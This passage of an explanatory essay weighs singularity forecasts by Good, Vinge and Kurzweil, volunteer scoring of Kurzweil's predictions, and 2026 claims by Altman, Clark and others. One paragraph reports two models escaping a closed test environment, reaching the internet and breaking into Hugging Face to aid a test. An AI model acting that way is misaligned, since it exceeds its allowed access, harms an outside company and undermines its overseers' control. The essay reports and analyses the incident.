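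The forecasters in the table only partly fit the pattern. Good's 1962 guess was 16 years ahead. The midpoint of Vinge's range, by Armstrong's rule, is 2017, which was 24 years ahead. The comparison with fusion power is fair to the field as a whole, but Kurzweil is an exception. He named 2029 in both 1999 and 2024, whereas a forecaster who always said "in thirty years" would have moved from 2029 to 2054.

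Armstrong and Sotala also gave reasons not to expect such forecasts to be good. Experts judge well when they see many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting the first human-level machine. Dates are also easier to predict for work that takes mainly labour and money, such as making faster chips, than for work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. It was proved with AI fourteen years later, in November 2026.

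In their view, anyone who predicts AI from the growth of computing power has to show that no new ideas are needed, and forecasters often skipped this step. AI did need some new ideas, including the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It dates from 2017, and nobody had included it in their growth curves. But much of the progress since then has come from making these networks larger and training them longer, which favours Moravec and Kurzweil.

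### How to mark a futurist's homework

Kurzweil is unusual in having published a long list of predictions for particular years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which came out in 1999, describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. He has marked the predictions for 2009 himself, and Armstrong organised volunteers to mark both years independently:

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
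|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining statements were partly right or impossible to decide. The first row comes from a note by Kurzweil that the science journalist John Rennie quotes in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. The volunteers' results for 2009 come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

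One reason for the gap is that the scorers disagreed about what counted as a prediction. They found 108, 147 or 172 in the same chapter. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks. Splitting could also lower his score, because if he based three further predictions on a technology that never caught on, the same mistake was counted four times.

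A bigger reason is that Kurzweil interpreted his predictions generously when he scored them. He had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves, and he illustrated the point with a jacket that had 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, counting cameras and music players as computers. He rated his prediction that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct", counting the printer on the desk and noting that a chip with several cores held several computers.

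Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. He marked predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years, because the book made its predictions by decade and his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries. He argued that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, Kapor would win the bet but Kurzweil would have been right about the future. This is a reasonable reply to somebody who says it will never happen, but a much less reasonable way to mark dated predictions, particularly for Kurzweil, who explains in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie points out that a company that had counted on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation in the 2000s could have been in trouble.

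Some of the volunteers may not have known how far a technology had spread, and one commenter suggested testing them on this. Many were readers of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, and had no reason to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. But their ignorance can hardly explain the gap between 86 per cent and 42 per cent. Kurzweil also got some facts wrong. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use in 2009, but according to Rennie they were still a niche product.

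None of the scores measures how hard the predictions were. Rennie notes that people in France were already using about three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers in 1987, three years before Kurzweil made the prediction of a public internet that admirers often credit him with. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for statements so specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) came to the same view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. But nobody had a good way to work out how many of the predictions would have come true by chance. A fair test would compare Kurzweil with other people who wrote about 2009 in the 1990s, and it might well favour him.

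His predictions for 2019 did worse, as one would expect of predictions made twice as far ahead. The 34 volunteers were unanimous on five of the 105 statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The volunteers gave the best mark to his prediction that there would still be a human underclass. He had also expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but looked true a few months later because of the pandemic.

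A commenter on the earlier assessment noticed that Kurzweil tended to expect too much of hardware and biology, and did better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for example, became good only shortly before his 2019 deadline. Of his two remaining forecasts, the one for 2029 is mainly about software, while the one for 2045 depends on extremely cheap hardware and on people merging with it, the areas where he has been least reliable.

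### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, began his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence was mostly AI's effect on work. Scientists told him they were two or three times as productive as before, and AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In a Fortune column, *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) thought that new research in which AI had begun to modify its own code supported Altman's claim.

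The image of the event horizon comes from Vinge's school of thought, but the essay doesn't share his view that the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable. Altman predicts the next ten years in some detail, including that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve, which is Kurzweil's idea. The image suits Altman's account better if it means only that there is no way back, since an astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special but could not return.

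One of his predictions has already come due. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could have new insights, and it did.

Altman went further in July 2026, telling the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself and progress may become hard to control. The interview came out a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them with the test. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own AI business, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in.

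In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group whether the incident proved Altman's claim. Jackson said no, because the models had set no goals of their own. They were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. He is right that the incident proves nothing about a singularity, but his distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, since Omohundro and Bostrom had warned about machines that do harm while pursuing the exact goal they were given. The break-in is better evidence for that warning than for Altman's claim or Musk's.

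Kurzweil's curve has no break, and he made predictions for 2099. The same article says that his singularity is an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, which is closer to Vinge's version.

Other technology executives have used gentler language or been less specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says people are in the "foothills" of the singularity, which implies that the approach has begun but the singularity itself is still ahead. Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, have talked about the singularity as something near or already here.

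The most careful case that the singularity has begun came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark told the audience of economists, bankers and officials that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

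Clark accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find, the trend Thorstad relied on, but thinks AI can reverse it. He said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, including one about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. They had also designed viruses from scratch and could increasingly run laboratory equipment. He put most weight on the same underlying technology being behind all of this.

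Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 essay twice, including the claim that people will have to throw out their old models because "a new reality rules". But the other passage begins with the condition that greater-than-human intelligence is driving progress. In Clark's examples, AI contributes to progress, sometimes decisively, while people still choose most of the questions. He also told the audience to expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so the acceleration that defines his singularity was still mostly a forecast. He claimed only that the singularity had begun, and his evidence supports that, but no one can know for certain until the rest has followed.

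In a podcast released on December 6th, Altman described the singularity as still to come, saying that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". He seemed to mean the next generation of models, which he expected to invent things that had been impossible, from new chips to perhaps space elevators. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. In July he had spoken as if the singularity were already under way, and nothing that happened between then and December could explain the change. He was using the word loosely, and probably for a different stage each time.

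Almost all these speakers have money at stake. A company that can persuade investors that the singularity has begun will find it easier to pay for data centres, and some people dismissed even the Hugging Face incident as a marketing stunt. Clark openly described himself as both a narrator of AI's development and one of the people driving it. But these speakers also see systems that nobody outside their companies has used, so their claims deserve attention. Altman's request for limits seems to go against his interests, and he called it a regretful conclusion, but common limits would also slow his competitors.

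Vinge wrote in 1993 that as the singularity came closer, it would loom over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace", and that it might still be a great surprise when it happened. The popularity of the word in 2026 fits his forecast, but an investment boom would explain it equally well.

### What 2026 looks like under each definition

Self-improvement has started in a limited sense. An article that the University of Sydney published in reply to Altman objects that a model never changes its own network while it is running. It may write code or produce training data for a better model, but people start and direct every round. This is correct but matters less than it seems to, because Good's machine only had to design a better machine, not rewrite itself, and a person could still start the process. There is no evidence of a runaway, because nobody has yet shown that each improvement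 makes the next one come sooner.

People are still arguing over whether an intelligence explosion is near, which is a sign that nothing very sudden has happened. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down before it starts. In September he had published a guest essay in which the writer Ramez Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent. In Vinge's novels, as Smith describes them, AI becomes godlike almost at once after it crosses a threshold, which would leave no time for this debate.

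Mathematics offers the best test of whether machines now surpass human understanding. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had worked on since 2002. The conjecture implies that no efficient program can find even a reasonably good approximate answer to many practical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later, after 167 years of human attempts. It took far less computing power than Yudkowsky had imagined in 2001, when he described a machine that turned the solar system into a computer to settle the question.

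On these problems, AI did what the best human specialists had failed to do. It is therefore superhuman at part of mathematics, but it falls well short of Good's machine, which had to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Today's systems still fail at some tasks that experienced engineers can finish. The proofs are also comprehensible. OpenAI published a version of its proof that a computer can check line by line, and a person can read the same lines, though understanding why they work may take a long time. This fits the milder claim that Vinge defended in 1998 much better than it fits his opaque wall. A surprising date alone doesn't show that a prediction horizon has arrived. Armstrong and Sotala said that nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, and at that time everyone working on it was human.

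The mathematical results are also the strongest evidence of acceleration, since two problems of that importance were solved within two months. But a single jump in ability would look the same at first. If a new system could solve a tenth of all open problems and nobody improved it, it would produce many results in the first year and almost none in the second, because it couldn't solve the problems that remained. The results of 2026 will count as acceleration if better systems sustain that pace.

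Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program can check it. A new drug has to go through years of trials in patients whether a person or a machine designed it. Clark thinks the gains will spread because the same models work in every field, and automated laboratories would help. Quiggin leans toward the view that AI will transform only a few fields. He isn't selling AI, but he has doubted Kurzweil in print for twenty-one years, so he also has a position to defend. So far, the evidence from outside software and mathematics fits Quiggin's view better than Clark's.

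The singularity is still far off by Kurzweil's measure, which requires the computers built in one year to perform a combined 10³⁵ or so calculations a second. Ten million AI chips, roughly the scale of a year's production today, perform about 10²² if each performs 10¹⁵. Closing that gap by 2045 would take 43 doublings, or one about every five months, much faster than Kurzweil assumed. He also described the singularity as people multiplying their intelligence by merging with machines, but for now people use AI through a screen.

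In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his slides for a conference, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one that lasts for years, "perhaps even with the exact beginning and end points a matter of debate". He gave Kurzweil's book as an example of the soft kind. If this is a soft takeoff, Altman and Clark could be right that it has begun, and no observation made in 2026 could prove them wrong. Vinge's 1993 forecast of an intelligence greater than any person's by 2030 is easier to check. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't yet replace an experienced engineer has only partly reached that level.
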